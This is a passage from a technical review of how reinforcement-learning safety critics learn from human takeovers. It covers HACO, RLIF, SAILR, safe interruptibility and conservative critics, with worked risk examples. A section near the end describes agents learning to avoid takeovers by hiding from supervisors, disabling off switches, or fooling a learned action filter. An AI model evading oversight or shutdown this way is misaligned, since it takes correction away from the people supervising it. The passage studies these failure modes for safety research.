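Li, Peng and Zhou then used camera-like overhead images in another simulator, CARLA, training in one town and testing in a second. HACO and the on-policy algorithm PPO each succeeded in 35% of episodes. HACO had 11.84 violations and used 8,000 training samples, compared with 80.84 violations and 500,000 samples for PPO. These results measure how well the driving policy performs in a new town, not whether Q^int could still predict takeovers there.

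Their theoretical result also concerns the supervised car rather than the critic. It puts an upper limit on the discounted total of failures during training:

V ≤ [ε + κ + γε²K′/(1 − γ)] / (1 − γ)

In this formula, ε limits how often the human acts unsafely, κ limits how often they miss an unsafe action by the agent, and K′ measures the range of actions they tolerate. With γ = 0.99, a miss rate of one in a thousand raises the limit by up to 0.1. The guarantee holds only while the human is supervising. The trained agents drove slowly and often gave way at junctions, which Li, Peng and Zhou attribute to supervisors slowing the car down to get it out of danger.

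### RLIF: a fixed penalty just before the takeover

HACO penalizes the action the agent proposed when the human took over, an action the car never carried out. RLIF applies a penalty of −1 to the last action the agent carried out before the takeover, regardless of how strongly the human disagreed with it.

The human may keep control for several steps, which go into the buffer with a reward of 0, like the agent's uneventful driving. The agent then resumes until the human takes over again. Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A policy that copied the driver would learn to brake at the last moment, whereas one that minimises takeovers can learn to avoid the situation.

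Labelling the last executed step makes little allowance for slow human reactions. The robot in the physical experiments received ten commands a second, so the penalized action began only about a tenth of a second before the takeover. The recursion carries some of the penalty back to earlier steps, but the last action still receives the full penalty, even if it was a correct attempt to recover.

### Why repeated takeovers don't add up to a probability

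Like RLIF's value, Q^int keeps counting takeovers after the first. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of needing help at each of three junctions. The expected number of takeovers is 1.5, but the probability of at least one is 87.5%. Discounting doesn't solve this. With γ = 0.99, an agent that needs help now and every 20 steps after that has a discounted count of about 5.5.

The same average count can also describe very different agents. One might need ten takeovers in one episode out of ten and none in the rest, while another needs exactly one in every episode. Both average one takeover per episode, but the chance that an episode includes a takeover is 10% for the first and 100% for the second. So a threshold of 0.1 on such a score doesn't mean the designer accepts a 10% risk.

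| Method | Labelled step | Cost | After the takeover | What the score estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaND | Every step from the takeover on | 1 per step | The takeover is permanent | Probability of a takeover by each planned step |
| HACO | First step of the takeover | 0 to 2 | Human steps cost 0 and the sum continues | Discounted total of disagreement at takeovers |
| RLIF | Last step before the takeover | 1 | Human steps cost 0 and the sum continues | Discounted number of takeovers |

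A designer can get a probability from logs like HACO's or RLIF's by using the failure critic's recursion with γ = 1 and setting c to 1 at the labelled step, which ends the episode there. The agent's driving after the human returns control can still be used as a new episode.

### How much the timing of takeovers teaches

RLIF only works if the timing of takeovers carries information. To test this, Luo and colleagues built simulated supervisors from an expert policy, which acts during a takeover, and a separate value function, which determines when to take over. The supervisor takes over with 95% probability if the value function scores the expert's action higher than the agent's by more than a set margin, and with 5% probability otherwise. Luo and colleagues compared this *value-based* timing with takeovers at random moments, using the same experts.

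In a task where a robot hand turns a pen, value-based timing led to average success rates of 64–88%, depending on the expert, while random timing led to 28–43%. In a simulated two-legged walker task, a score of 100 matches a good reference policy. With an expert that scored only about 20, the agent reached 103 with value-based timing and 19 with random timing.

The walker with the best expert, however, scored 109 with value-based timing and 107 with random timing. Random penalties carry no information about which actions are dangerous, so the agent presumably learned from the good actions in its buffer. A successful policy is therefore weak evidence that its value function predicts takeovers well.

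Another test on the walker varied the quality of the judge and the expert separately. With a good judge, replacing the best expert with the worst lowered the score only from 109 to 103. Keeping the worst expert but replacing the good judge with a poor one lowered it from 103 to 34. This method therefore depends more on the supervisor's ability to recognise trouble than on their ability to drive.

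### What RLIF's theory assumes

Luo and colleagues also derive a limit on how far RLIF's policy can fall short of the best possible one:

V* − V^RLIF ≤ min{V* − V^ref, V* − V^exp} + δε/(1 − γ)

V* is the value of the best policy, V^exp is the value of the expert's policy, and V^ref is the value of the policy behind the supervisor's judgement. δ is the supervisor's margin. ε is the higher of two rates: how often the learned policy's choices differ from the expert's, and how often they differ from those of the policy behind the supervisor's judgement. The limit for DAgger, an imitation method that copies the expert's corrections, has V* − V^exp where the limit for RLIF has the minimum. RLIF can therefore benefit when people judge better than they act.

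The last term can be large. Rewards in the analysis lie between 0 and 1, so with γ = 0.99 the total discounted reward can't exceed 100. If δ is 0.2 and the policy differs from the expert or the judge half the time, the term is 10. The guarantee is weaker if the supervisor intervenes only over large mistakes.

The proof assumes that the supervisor follows the simulated rule, with a better-than-even chance of applying it correctly, and that neither the expert's policy nor the judge's would trigger takeovers. It also assumes that the judge's values are known and that the learning algorithm finds the best policy for the takeover reward. Luo and colleagues conclude from this that RLIF is at least as good as DAgger. However, they compare only upper limits, and they treat ε as the same in both, although RLIF's ε is the larger of two disagreement rates and DAgger's is one of those two. The theory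 is about the policy's reward, so it doesn't guarantee accurate scores for individual actions.

### RLIF with real people

Under the rule in the proof, the supervisor judges each action on its own, but the real supervisors in *Q-OIL* often reacted to slow progress. The robot's actions were about as good just before a takeover as at other times. When a supervisor takes over because progress is slow, no single action deserves the penalty, so penalizing the last one before the takeover is somewhat arbitrary.

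RLIF has still worked with a real person. Luo and colleagues had an operator supervise a robot arm that had to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm. After about 20 minutes of training, the arm succeeded in all 20 test trials. It also unfolded a cloth in 95% of trials.

In *Q-OIL*'s own comparison, four people supervised robots on two simulated tasks, and RLIF failed to learn either within budgets of 8,000 and 12,000 steps. Another method, which used the task reward and didn't penalise takeovers, also failed within those budgets, so the comparison doesn't show that the takeover penalty caused RLIF's failure. RLIF's earlier success with one operator may still not carry over to other people and tasks.

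### Spreading and shifting the blame

Later methods often keep the takeover penalty but change where it falls. *Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026) spreads it over the last three steps before a takeover, which is just under half a second on the robot used. The penalty is 0.05 for the last step, 0.03 for the one before and 0.018 for the earliest, because earlier actions are less certain to have contributed. Only the first two takeovers in an episode are penalized, so the total can't exceed about 0.2, compared with a reward of 10 for success.

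With this small penalty, the full method reached 100% success on an easy peg-insertion task in 8 minutes. Without the penalty, it reached 92% after 30 minutes and still needed frequent takeovers. The cap makes sense for a robot that mainly has to learn its task, but a safety critic trained on these labels could not distinguish an episode with two takeovers from one with ten.

Moving a penalty later can also help. *ROVE* (2026), a method for humanoid robots, places it after an adaptation stage at the start of each takeover, while the operator's movements are still aligning with the robot's. In a whiteboard-erasing task, the default version succeeded 80% of the time. A longer critic horizon lowered this to 65%, and also moving the penalty to the start of the takeover lowered it to 50%. The early movements had become mixed with the examples of good recovery, which made their value estimates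 too optimistic. ROVE's later penalty is meant to avoid crediting the human for movements that aren't yet a correction, whereas HACO's cosine is meant to avoid blaming the agent for a correct action.

### Other uses of the takeover signal

Some successors to HACO keep its way of comparing the human's action with the one it overrode. *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (Peng, Mo and colleagues, 2025) labels the human's actions with high values and the overridden actions with low ones, and spreads these values recursively to unlabelled steps. The resulting values measure the supervisor's preferences. A low value may mean that an action is dangerous or just a worse way of doing the task, so the values would need separate checks before anyone used them as risk scores.

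*HAIM-DRL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) keeps both of HACO's critics and adds a third for disturbance to traffic. The new critic uses a model of how drivers follow the car in front to predict how an action would slow the vehicles behind. This gives the agent an incentive to drive considerately even if the supervisor doesn't notice those vehicles. Huang and colleagues assume an expert who rarely misses danger, and argue that experts with different habits can all keep training safe. Those experts can still produce different critics, because each expert's habits determine which steps get a label.

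In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a learned agent decides when to intervene, what to do and when to hand back control, and a human can still take over as a backstop. A log from such a system contains interventions by both. If it doesn't record who made each one, a critic trained on it will partly predict the agent's decisions instead of the human's.

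## Handling takeovers and failures in the same log

A log of supervised operation usually contains takeovers and a few failures that the supervisor didn't prevent. A designer training a failure critic on it can't ignore the takeovers, because each one changed what happened next.

### How rescues make danger look safe

Suppose a robot works on a raised platform and can be in two risky states, "near" and "edge". From near, it reaches the edge with probability 0.4 and otherwise finishes its task safely. At the edge, it falls with probability 0.5 and otherwise finishes safely. With γ = 1 and no supervisor, the risk of a fall is 0.5 at the edge and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 from near.

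Now a person supervises the robot. They take over with probability 0.2 when it is near and 0.9 when it is at the edge, and the robot always finishes safely after a takeover. For the moment, assume that their decision has nothing to do with whether the robot was about to fall. On average, 1,000 visits to near then turn out like this:

| Outcome | Episodes |
|---|---|
| Takeover at near | 200 |
| No takeover, robot finishes without reaching the edge | 480 |
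| Takeover at the edge | 288 |
| No takeover, robot reaches the edge and falls | 16 |
| No takeover, robot reaches the edge and finishes safely | 16 |

A naive failure critic sets c to 1 for a fall and 0 for everything else, and treats a rescue as an ordinary step. The robot reached the edge 320 times and fell 16 times, so the critic's score for the edge is 0.05. Its score for near is 16 in 1,000, or 0.016. The recursion gives the same numbers, 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 and 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.016. The true risks are at least ten times higher. More data of the same kind won't fix the error, and a better supervisor makes it worse. If the person took over in 99% of visits to the edge, the score there would fall to 0.005.

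The naive scores measure how often the robot falls while this person is supervising. That is enough if the protection stays on, as it does in Recovery RL. But a designer who wants to know whether the robot can work alone needs the 0.2 and the 0.5.

A takeover critic makes the opposite error here. Its score is 0.9 at the edge and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.488 at near, more than twice the true risk of a fall.

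Hospital data can hide risk in the same way. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) describes a 1990s project that aimed to use models to decide which pneumonia patients could safely stay out of hospital. The models learned that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others.

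### Leaving the takeovers out

One remedy is to drop the takeover transitions and train only on steps where the agent kept control. This treats the agent's own course as censored at the takeover. At the edge, 32 visits remain and 16 of them end in a fall, so the critic learns the correct score of 0.5. At the near state, 800 visits remain and 320 of them lead to the edge, so the recursion gives the correct score of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

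Dropping whole episodes that contain a takeover doesn't work, because it removes 90% of the episodes that reached the edge but none of the 480 that finished without reaching it or needing help. The remaining 512 episodes include 16 falls, so near gets a score of about 0.031, and the robot seems to reach the edge from near only about 6% of the time. If the designer drops only the takeover transition, an episode with a takeover at the edge still shows that the robot got there from near.

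Deleting interrupted episodes can reverse an agent's choice between two actions. *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example in which action b is worth γ/2 and action a is worth γ/3. One of the states that a can lead to always triggers an interruption. If the designer deletes every interrupted episode, the estimate for a rises to 2γ/3. The agent then prefers a, which makes interruptions more likely.

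Some critics, such as Ju and colleagues', learn from whole episodes rather than from the recursion, and the designer can correct their bias with *inverse-probability weighting*. *Prediction meets causal inference* (van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues, 2020) describes this method for medical prediction models. Each episode without a takeover gets a weight of 1 divided by its probability of avoiding one. In the example, an episode that never reaches the edge gets a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25, and one that passes through the edge gets 1/(0.8 × 0.1) = 12.5. The 16 falls then count as 200 and all 512 episodes count as 1,000, which gives the correct risk of 0.2.

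The designer must know or estimate the takeover probabilities to calculate these weights. The estimate is also sensitive to chance, because each edge visit without a takeover represents 12.5 episodes. If 20 of the 32 visits had ended in a fall instead of 16, the estimated risk at near would be 0.25. Dropping single transitions has the same weakness because it relies on the same 32 visits, and both methods require the 16 falls to have happened.

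### When the supervisor can see a fall coming

A good supervisor takes over more often when the robot is more likely to fail. Suppose half of the visits to the edge happen on a wet floor, where the robot always falls, and half on a dry floor, where it never does. The supervisor can usually tell whether the floor is wet, but the log doesn't record it. They take over in 98% of the wet visits and 82% of the dry ones, so the overall takeover rate at the edge is still 90%.

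Of the 320 visits to the edge, an average of 3.2 wet and 28.8 dry ones now go ahead without a takeover. If the designer drops the takeover transitions, the critic learns a risk of 0.1 at the edge and 0.04 at near. The true risks are still 0.5 and 0.2, because only the person's choice of when to step in has changed.

Now suppose the person foresees every fall. They take over in all of the wet visits and 80% of the dry ones, and none of the remaining 32 visits ends in a fall. The critic's score is 0 at both edge and near. Reweighting can't help, because there are no falls to reweight. The same log could come from a robot that never falls at the edge and a nervous supervisor who takes over at random 90% of the time. From this log alone, the true risk at the edge could be anything from 0 to 0.9.

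Van Geloven and colleagues name the assumptions that fail here. Their paper lists three conditions for estimating what would have happened without treatment, and each has a counterpart for a supervised robot:

- *Exchangeability* requires the log to include everything that both influenced the takeovers and helps to predict failure.
- *Positivity* requires that, in every kind of situation, the agent sometimes keeps control.
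- *Consistency* requires the robot, when it works alone, to behave as it did in the parts of the log without a takeover.

A moisture sensor would solve the problem with the 98% supervisor. The critic could then learn from the few visits without a takeover that the risk is 1 on a wet floor and 0 on a dry one. The sensor would not help with the supervisor who foresees every fall, because the robot never keeps control on a wet floor, so positivity fails.

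A designer can check positivity by counting, at least for situations that the log distinguishes. Exchangeability is harder to check. Van Geloven and colleagues point out that the data can't be used to test whether treatment decisions depended only on recorded information, and that only the people who made the decisions can confirm it. For a robot, the designer would have to ask the supervisors what they were reacting to. The same problem affects tests of a finished critic. *Accounting for treatment use when validating a prognostic model* (2017) warns that excluding treated patients gives correct results for untreated ones only if treatment is unrelated to other factors that predict the outcome. A critic tested only on episodes without takeovers could therefore look more or less accurate than it is.

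### Four ways to treat a takeover

A designer can treat a takeover as an ordinary transition, a terminal failure, a censored transition, or an outcome with its own label. The scores below are for the original example, in which takeovers don't depend on whether the robot was about to fall.

| Treatment of a takeover | Score at near | Score at edge | What the score estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transition | 0.016 | 0.05 | Risk of a fall with this supervisor present |
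| Terminal failure | 0.504 | 0.95 | Risk of a fall or a takeover |
| Censored transition | 0.2 | 0.5 | Risk of a fall without a supervisor, if the assumptions hold |
| Separate label | 0.016 fall, 0.488 takeover | 0.05 fall, 0.9 takeover | Which of the two happens first |

Treating a takeover as a failure is simple and cautious, but it gives a needless takeover the same weight as one that narrowly prevented a failure. Caruana and colleagues say that a similar fix to the pneumonia data, relabelling patients with asthma as deaths to reflect the care they received, would confuse care with death.

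The first two treatments are more useful together because they bound the true risk. The ordinary-transition score is the risk if no takeover prevented a fall, and the terminal-failure score is the risk if every takeover did. Apart from sampling error, the true risk at near must therefore lie between 0.016 and 0.504, however well the supervisor can see a fall coming. The range is wide because the person took over so often. Fewer takeovers would narrow it, but the robot would also fall more often.

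Censoring gives a single estimate instead of a range, but the estimate can be badly wrong if the supervisor knew something that wasn't in the log. The error usually makes the system look safer than it is, since people tend to take over when they have reason to expect a failure.

A separate label for takeovers keeps the most information. The designer can add the two scores to get the terminal-failure score, or use the fall score alone. Reviewers can also go through the takeovers later and estimate how many prevented a fall. In the example, 184 of the 488 takeovers did, or 38%, and 0.016 + 0.38 × 0.488 gives back the true risk of 0.2. But the reviewers have to judge what would have happened without the takeover, and they may be no better at that than the supervisor was.

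### SAILR: ending the episode at an intervention

Treating an intervention as a terminal failure can produce a safe policy, even though it overstates the risk. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, prove this for SAILR, a method in which a program intervenes instead of a person.

SAILR has a recovery policy, which the researchers call the *backup policy* μ. The rule for intervening compares the proposed action with what the backup policy would do:

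Q(s, a) − Q(s, μ) > η

Q(s, a) is the estimated risk of taking action a and then following the backup policy, Q(s, μ) is the risk of following the backup policy immediately, and η is a threshold. Suppose the backup policy has a 60% chance of failure in some state. A filter that rejects every action with a risk above 10% would block every action there, even though switching to the backup policy would hardly reduce the risk. SAILR's rule lets the agent act unless its action is clearly riskier than following the backup policy.

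SAILR trains the agent on its own steps up to the intervention and the action it proposed at that point, but not on what the backup policy does. It treats the proposed action as if it had ended the episode with a penalty of −1. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can solve this artificial version of the task, called the *surrogate problem*, without handling a separate safety constraint.

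The main theorem is about the learned policy π when it runs in the real task without any interventions. It puts one limit on how much reward π loses compared with any other policy π*, and another on how likely π is to become unsafe:

Return(π*) − Return(π) ≤ 2P/(1 − γ) + ε

Risk(π) ≤ Q(start, μ) + (σ + η)/(1 − γ) + ε

P is the discounted probability that π* would trigger an intervention. ε measures how far π falls short of the best solution to the surrogate problem. σ measures how far Q can understate the backup policy's risk in a one-step-ahead check. The learned policy is therefore about as safe as the backup policy, allowing for errors.

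The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- Unsafe states are permanent and give no reward, and all other rewards lie between 0 and 1.
- The backup policy is safe from the starting state, though it doesn't have to be safe everywhere. Otherwise the limit on risk still holds but is too high to be useful.
- The estimate Q meets the condition that defines σ in every safe state and for every action.
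- Whenever the rule blocks an action, at least one other action in that state is allowed. Wagener and colleagues call such a set of blocked actions *partial*. SAILR's rule has this property if η isn't negative and the agent can take the same actions as the backup policy.
- The learning algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy for the surrogate problem.

The last assumption is demanding. With γ = 0.99, the highest possible return is 100. A policy that falls one point short of the best one would normally count as a success, but then ε = 1 and the limit on risk is at least 1, which is useless to the designer. A larger penalty lowers the limit on risk, because that limit divides ε by the size of the penalty in the general version of the result. But a larger penalty also weakens the limit on lost reward.

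Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR on two simulated robots. One was a half-cheetah, a two-legged runner that earned reward for speed but had to keep one part of its body within a range of heights. SAILR had far fewer safety violations during training than three standard methods for constrained learning. The researchers also compared a simple intervention rule, which used only the predicted height after the next action, with one that planned several steps ahead. The robot had no violations in training with the simple rule, but the policy it learned was consistently unsafe without interventions, while the policy learned with the planning rule was consistently safe. The researchers think the simple rule failed because it may have blocked every action in some states, so the agent could not learn a safe alternative there.

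A clean training log therefore doesn't establish that a policy is safe. The theorem also doesn't transfer easily to human supervisors. The person in the example takes over in 20% of visits to the near state, whatever the robot does, so every action there can lead to a takeover. An agent trained on the surrogate problem would learn to avoid that state altogether if it could, even if the task required going there.

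### When frequent overrides destabilise the critic

Overrides can also disrupt learning. Cao, Zhao and colleagues studied this in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026), using a simulation in which the learning policy had to balance a pole on a cart while moving the cart to a target. A fixed safety controller took over whenever the system came too close to its limits, and it always steered the cart back to the centre of the track.

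The researchers placed the target at the centre, 0.1 metres from it or 0.2 metres from it. In the last two cases, the policy and the safety controller had different goal positions for the cart. Interventions became less frequent until about 20,000 steps, then stopped declining. At around the same time, the critic's loss rose sharply and the policy stopped improving.

Cao and colleagues give two main reasons. When the controller overrides the agent, many proposed actions lead to the same result, so the critic can't learn which were better. The switch from one controller to the other also makes the outcome change abruptly around the point of intervention, which is hard for a network to learn. They suspect that the critic then makes large errors about actions it has little data on.

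Their own method, AutoSafe, blends the two actions instead of switching between them:

executed action = (1 − λ) × agent's action + λ × safe action

The weight λ is 0 when the system is far from danger and rises to 1 at the safety limit. The agent still has some influence on the outcome near the limit, so the critic can learn from its choices there. In the main cart-pole test, AutoSafe and the switching method had no violations, but AutoSafe's average return was 478, compared with 385 for the switching method. On a simulated quadrotor, AutoSafe's average return was 741, compared with 18 for the switching method, and the switching method averaged 50 violations while AutoSafe had none.

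The critic in these tests estimated task reward, not risk, and the overrides came from a program. The critic's loss rose while learning stalled, but that doesn't prove that the rise caused the stall. Still, a safety critic's training data would be ambiguous in the same way if its log paired the agent's proposals with the results of a rescue. In the platform example, a reckless proposal and a careful one would both seem to lead to a safe finish. People can create the same conflict of goals as the safety controller did, for example when a supervisor wants a car to drive more slowly than the speed that maximizes its reward.

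### Which learning rules ignore interruptions

Whether interruptions bias a learning algorithm depends partly on how it updates its estimates. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, call an agent *safely interruptible* if it learns to act as though nobody will ever interrupt it again. In their example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. The robot loses the reward for those trips and may learn to stay indoors, although the designer wanted it to go out.

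Their solution treats an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy rather than as part of the environment. During an interruption, the agent follows a separate *interruption policy*. The question is then whether the agent's estimates include the effects of that policy. Three learning rules differ only in the next action they use:

| Rule | Next action in the update | Effect of interruptions |
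|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The action with the highest estimated value | None in the long run |
| Sarsa | The action that the agent actually carried out | Lasting bias |
| Safe Sarsa | A new sample from the agent's own policy | None in the long run |

The same difference explains the naive failure critic's error. Suppose the log stores the action carried out at each step, so a takeover at the edge appears as a human action with a risk of 0. The robot's own action there has a risk of 0.5. Sarsa averages over the logged actions, which gives the edge a score of 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.05 and the robot's action at near a score of 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. Safe Sarsa uses the action the robot would have taken at the edge, with its risk of 0.5, so the action at near gets the correct score of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

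Srinivasan and colleagues' critic, which takes the next action from recorded data, would make Sarsa's error on a supervised log.

Q-learning needs more care here. A safety critic minimizes risk instead of maximizing reward, so its version of Q-learning would pick the safest action at the edge. If the robot can do what the human did, that action has a risk of 0, and near also gets a score of 0. This is the correct risk for the best possible policy, but it is too low for a robot that still falls half the time at the edge. Safe Sarsa's rule is better for estimating the current policy's risk.

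Orseau and Armstrong prove their results for a finite set of states in which the agent can get from any state to any other and tries every action infinitely often. This requires the probability of an interruption to stay below 1 during learning, although it can approach 1 over time. In practice, the agent must sometimes ignore the stop button. This requirement serves the same purpose as positivity in the platform example, where the critic needed some visits to the edge without a takeover. Safe Sarsa also can't correct for a supervisor who reacts to a wet floor that is missing from the recorded state.

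Whether a learning rule ignores interruptions depends on where the next action in its update comes from. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of simple test environments, instead explains the difference between the rules by saying that off-policy algorithms are safely interruptible and on-policy ones are not. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that this isn't quite right, because Safe Sarsa learns about the agent's current policy yet ignores interruptions. They also show that methods that search directly for the policy with the highest total reward, such as evolution strategies, adapt fully to interruptions, because they score a policy only by the reward it ends up with.

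### Penalising takeovers gives up indifference

Orseau and Armstrong want an agent that neither avoids interruptions nor seeks them. Methods that penalise takeovers, such as RLIF, HACO and SAILR, teach the agent to avoid them. This makes sense if people take over because the agent is doing something dangerous, but less sense for the warehouse robot, which people interrupt because of rain. A penalty for each shutdown would give the robot another reason to stay inside.

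An agent can also avoid takeovers without becoming safer, and Langlois and Everitt describe two ways. It can move to situations where interference is less likely, for example by hiding from its supervisor or disabling an off switch. It can also change what it proposes so that the supervisor or filter doesn't react. They cite the human-intervention work behind HIRL, in which an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled a learned action filter. Losing reward during an interruption can be enough to cause such behaviour, even without an explicit penalty.

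How much this matters depends on what the agent can do. A robot arm bolted to a table has few ways to avoid takeovers except by doing the task better or, like the car trained with a fixed cost in the HACO experiments, by doing nothing. A mobile robot may also be able to avoid them by leaving the supervisor's view. A designer can reduce the risk by using takeovers only to decide which transitions to censor, without penalizing them. But the critic then learns nothing from the supervisor's judgement that a situation was dangerous, and has to rely on failures the supervisor missed.

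Indifference isn't always the right aim either. Orseau and Armstrong mention an agent that someone switches off for an hour at 2 a.m. every night. It should expect the interruption and leave its work in a safe state beforehand, without resisting the shutdown. They suggest that this case may need a completely different solution.

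## How cautious each critic becomes and where to set the threshold

A safety critic is too cautious if it blocks actions that would have gone well, and not cautious enough if it allows dangerous ones. Training on supervised logs can cause either error. In the platform example, the true risk of a fall is 0.2 at near and 0.5 at the edge. The takeover critic overestimates these risks, scoring them 0.488 and 0.9. The naive failure critic underestimates them, at 0.016 and 0.05, because it treats rescues as ordinary steps. Both critics correctly rank the edge as more dangerous than near, but a risk threshold depends on the scores themselves, so a designer has to know what raised or lowered them before choosing a threshold.

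### Why failure critics misjudge danger

Having few failures to learn from can lower or raise a critic's scores. If a robot passes through a state 100 times without falling, its true risk there could still be as high as 3%, but a critic trained on those visits would put it near 0. Designers often compensate by repeating the few failures they have when training the critic, as Ju and colleagues do, which raises the scores.

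Actions the robot never tried can also cause both errors. A plain critic may score them as safe, while a critic that treats unfamiliarity as danger may block them unnecessarily. Ju and colleagues saw the second error in a version of their critic that scores only states and uses a standard model of the robot's motion to predict the next state. When conditions changed, this critic sometimes predicted much more danger than a reference estimate did. These false alarms coincided with disagreement among the critic's networks, and they made the safety filter correct actions that needed no correction. A version that scored states and actions together was more robust.

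The score also depends on whose behaviour the critic assumes after the next action. Suppose a skilled recovery policy would fall at the edge 10% of the time and a random policy would fall 80% of the time. If both go from near to the edge as often as the robot does, near gets a score of 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 with the first policy and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 with the second.

*Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yuan and Ren, 2023) compared these two choices on a simulated robot that had to reach a target among obstacles. A recovery policy took over as in Recovery RL. One critic estimated the risk of a policy that explored at random, and another estimated the risk of a recovery policy trained directly to avoid obstacles. A third version replaced the critic with the distance to the nearest obstacle. The random policy's critic led to the most reward and the fewest violations, followed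 by the distance measure and then the recovery policy's critic.

Wang and colleagues mapped the scores and found that the random policy's risk fell evenly in all directions with distance from an obstacle, while the recovery policy's risk did not. A policy that can escape from most places probably gives an uneven warning. Srinivasan and colleagues saw pessimism from reckless early policies as a fault, but in this comparison pessimism left the robot room to turn away. The comparison used only one navigation environment. Critics with lower scores also need lower thresholds, so part of the difference may come from the threshold.

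### Overestimating danger on purpose

Some designers make the critic pessimistic deliberately. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, add a term to the critic's training loss:

Loss = α (E_data[Q(s, a)] − E_policy[Q(s, a)]) + ½ E[(Q(s, a) − target)²]

The first part compares the average score of the actions in the data with the average score of the actions the current policy would choose in the same states. Minimising it raises the scores of the policy's actions and lowers the scores of the recorded actions, and the weight α controls how strongly. The second part is the usual squared error against the right-hand side of the recursion.

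The effect is easiest to see in a critic that stores its scores in a table instead of a network. The loss is then lowest when each score equals its target plus α(π/β − 1), where π is how often the policy chooses the action in that state and β is how often the action appears there in the data. With α = 0.05, an action that the policy chooses 60% of the time but that makes up 20% of the data scores 0.10 above its target. An action that the policy chooses 10% of the time but that makes up half of the data scores 0.04 below its target. The extra caution therefore falls on actions that the policy favours but has rarely carried out.

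On a supervised log, this can make a failure critic more cautious wherever the supervisor often intervened. If a person overrides the robot in 90% of visits to the edge and the log stores the human's actions, the robot's own action makes up only 10% of the data there. With the same α, that action's score rises by 0.05 × (1/0.1 − 1) = 0.45, even with no additional falls.

During training, Bharadhwaj and colleagues set the risk threshold again after each round of episodes:

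ε = (1 − γ)(χ − average failures per episode in the last round)

Here χ is the failure rate the designer will accept. With χ = 0.03 and γ = 0.99, the threshold is 0.0003 after a round without failures, and 0 or below if at least 3% of episodes failed. Few actions would score below such a low threshold. The agent draws 100 candidate actions and takes the one with the lowest score, even if none is below the threshold, so the order of the scores matters more than their values.

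The paper's main theorem limits the failure probability after each update of the policy, with high probability:

Risk(new policy) ≤ χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) γA/(1 − γ)²

ζ is the error from estimating the failure rate with a limited number of episodes, and Δ is the critic's average overestimate. δ limits how much the policy may change in one update. A is the largest change in risk, in any one state, from taking the new policy's action instead of the old one's. The overestimate has a minus sign, so a more pessimistic critic gives a lower limit.

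The last term can easily be much larger than the others. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, it is 1,400 × A, which exceeds 1 if the new policy changes the risk in some state by more than 0.07 percentage points. The critic would have to overestimate the risk by 14 × A to cancel this term. The limit is therefore informative only if the policy changes very slowly or the critic is pessimistic enough. The theorem can't guarantee that a partly trained network is pessimistic at all.

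Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks, including pushing a block without toppling it and walking on four legs without falling. It cut the failure rate by up to half compared with earlier safe-exploration methods and earned similar or higher reward. One rival method, whose critic relied on disagreement within an ensemble, also reduced failures to nearly zero, but later in training.

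A stricter χ led to fewer failures and slower learning. Even with χ = 0, quite a few failures occurred, mostly early in training, when the critic was still inaccurate. Average failures dropped below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes. By another theorem, if the designer shrinks χ in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the amount of experience so far, the total number of failures grows no faster than √t. Four times as much training would then roughly double the bound on total failures.

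### Adding caution only where the critic is unsure

A critic that scores everything as dangerous gives the policy little information about which way is safer. Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026) therefore vary the extra caution from one example to the next in *Safe But Not Sorry*. For each recorded action, their Uncertain Safety Critic calculates u, which measures how much a small change to that example would alter the critic's parameters. The weight of the conservative term is log(1 + u), doubled if the predicted cost is above the batch average. After each update, the method also moves the scores of the most uncertain examples towards those of similar examples with low uncertainty.

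The table gives the average reward and average safety cost per episode. The first four tasks involve a simulated car among hazards, FetchReach involves a robot arm, and HalfCheetah involves a runner with a speed limit.

| Task | Standard critic, reward / cost | Conservative critic, reward / cost | Uncertain Safety Critic, reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 6.60 / 1.02 | 6.56 / 1.03 | 6.55 / 0.96 |
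| CarGoal2 | 7.54 / 5.65 | 8.65 / 5.28 | 8.84 / 5.05 |
| CarButton1 | 5.12 / 5.96 | 5.48 / 5.57 | 6.38 / 6.01 |
| CarButton2 | 2.48 / 4.04 | 6.45 / 6.49 | 7.69 / 6.32 |
| FetchReach | 1.98 / 3.18 | −1.53 / 3.91 | 3.92 / 3.20 |
| HalfCheetah | 3.19 / 0.32 | 4.13 / 2.71 | 3.76 / 0.20 |

Bethell and colleagues report about 40% fewer safety violations. The only comparison they describe this way is on CarButton1, where the cost fell 37%, from 9.50 for an agent with no safety critic to 6.01 with the new critic. The new critic did not lower the cost on that task relative to the standard critic. Its clearer advantage over the standard critic is in reward, which was higher on five of the six tasks.

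The other headline figure, a reduction of about 83% in cost-gradient error, does compare the new critic with the standard one. The cost gradient is the slope of the critic's scores, which a policy uses to determine how to change its action to reduce the danger. On CarGoal2, the error in this slope was 0.58 for the standard critic and 0.10 for the new one. The conservative critic's error was 1.95, although it was the best of the three at separating safe from unsafe areas.

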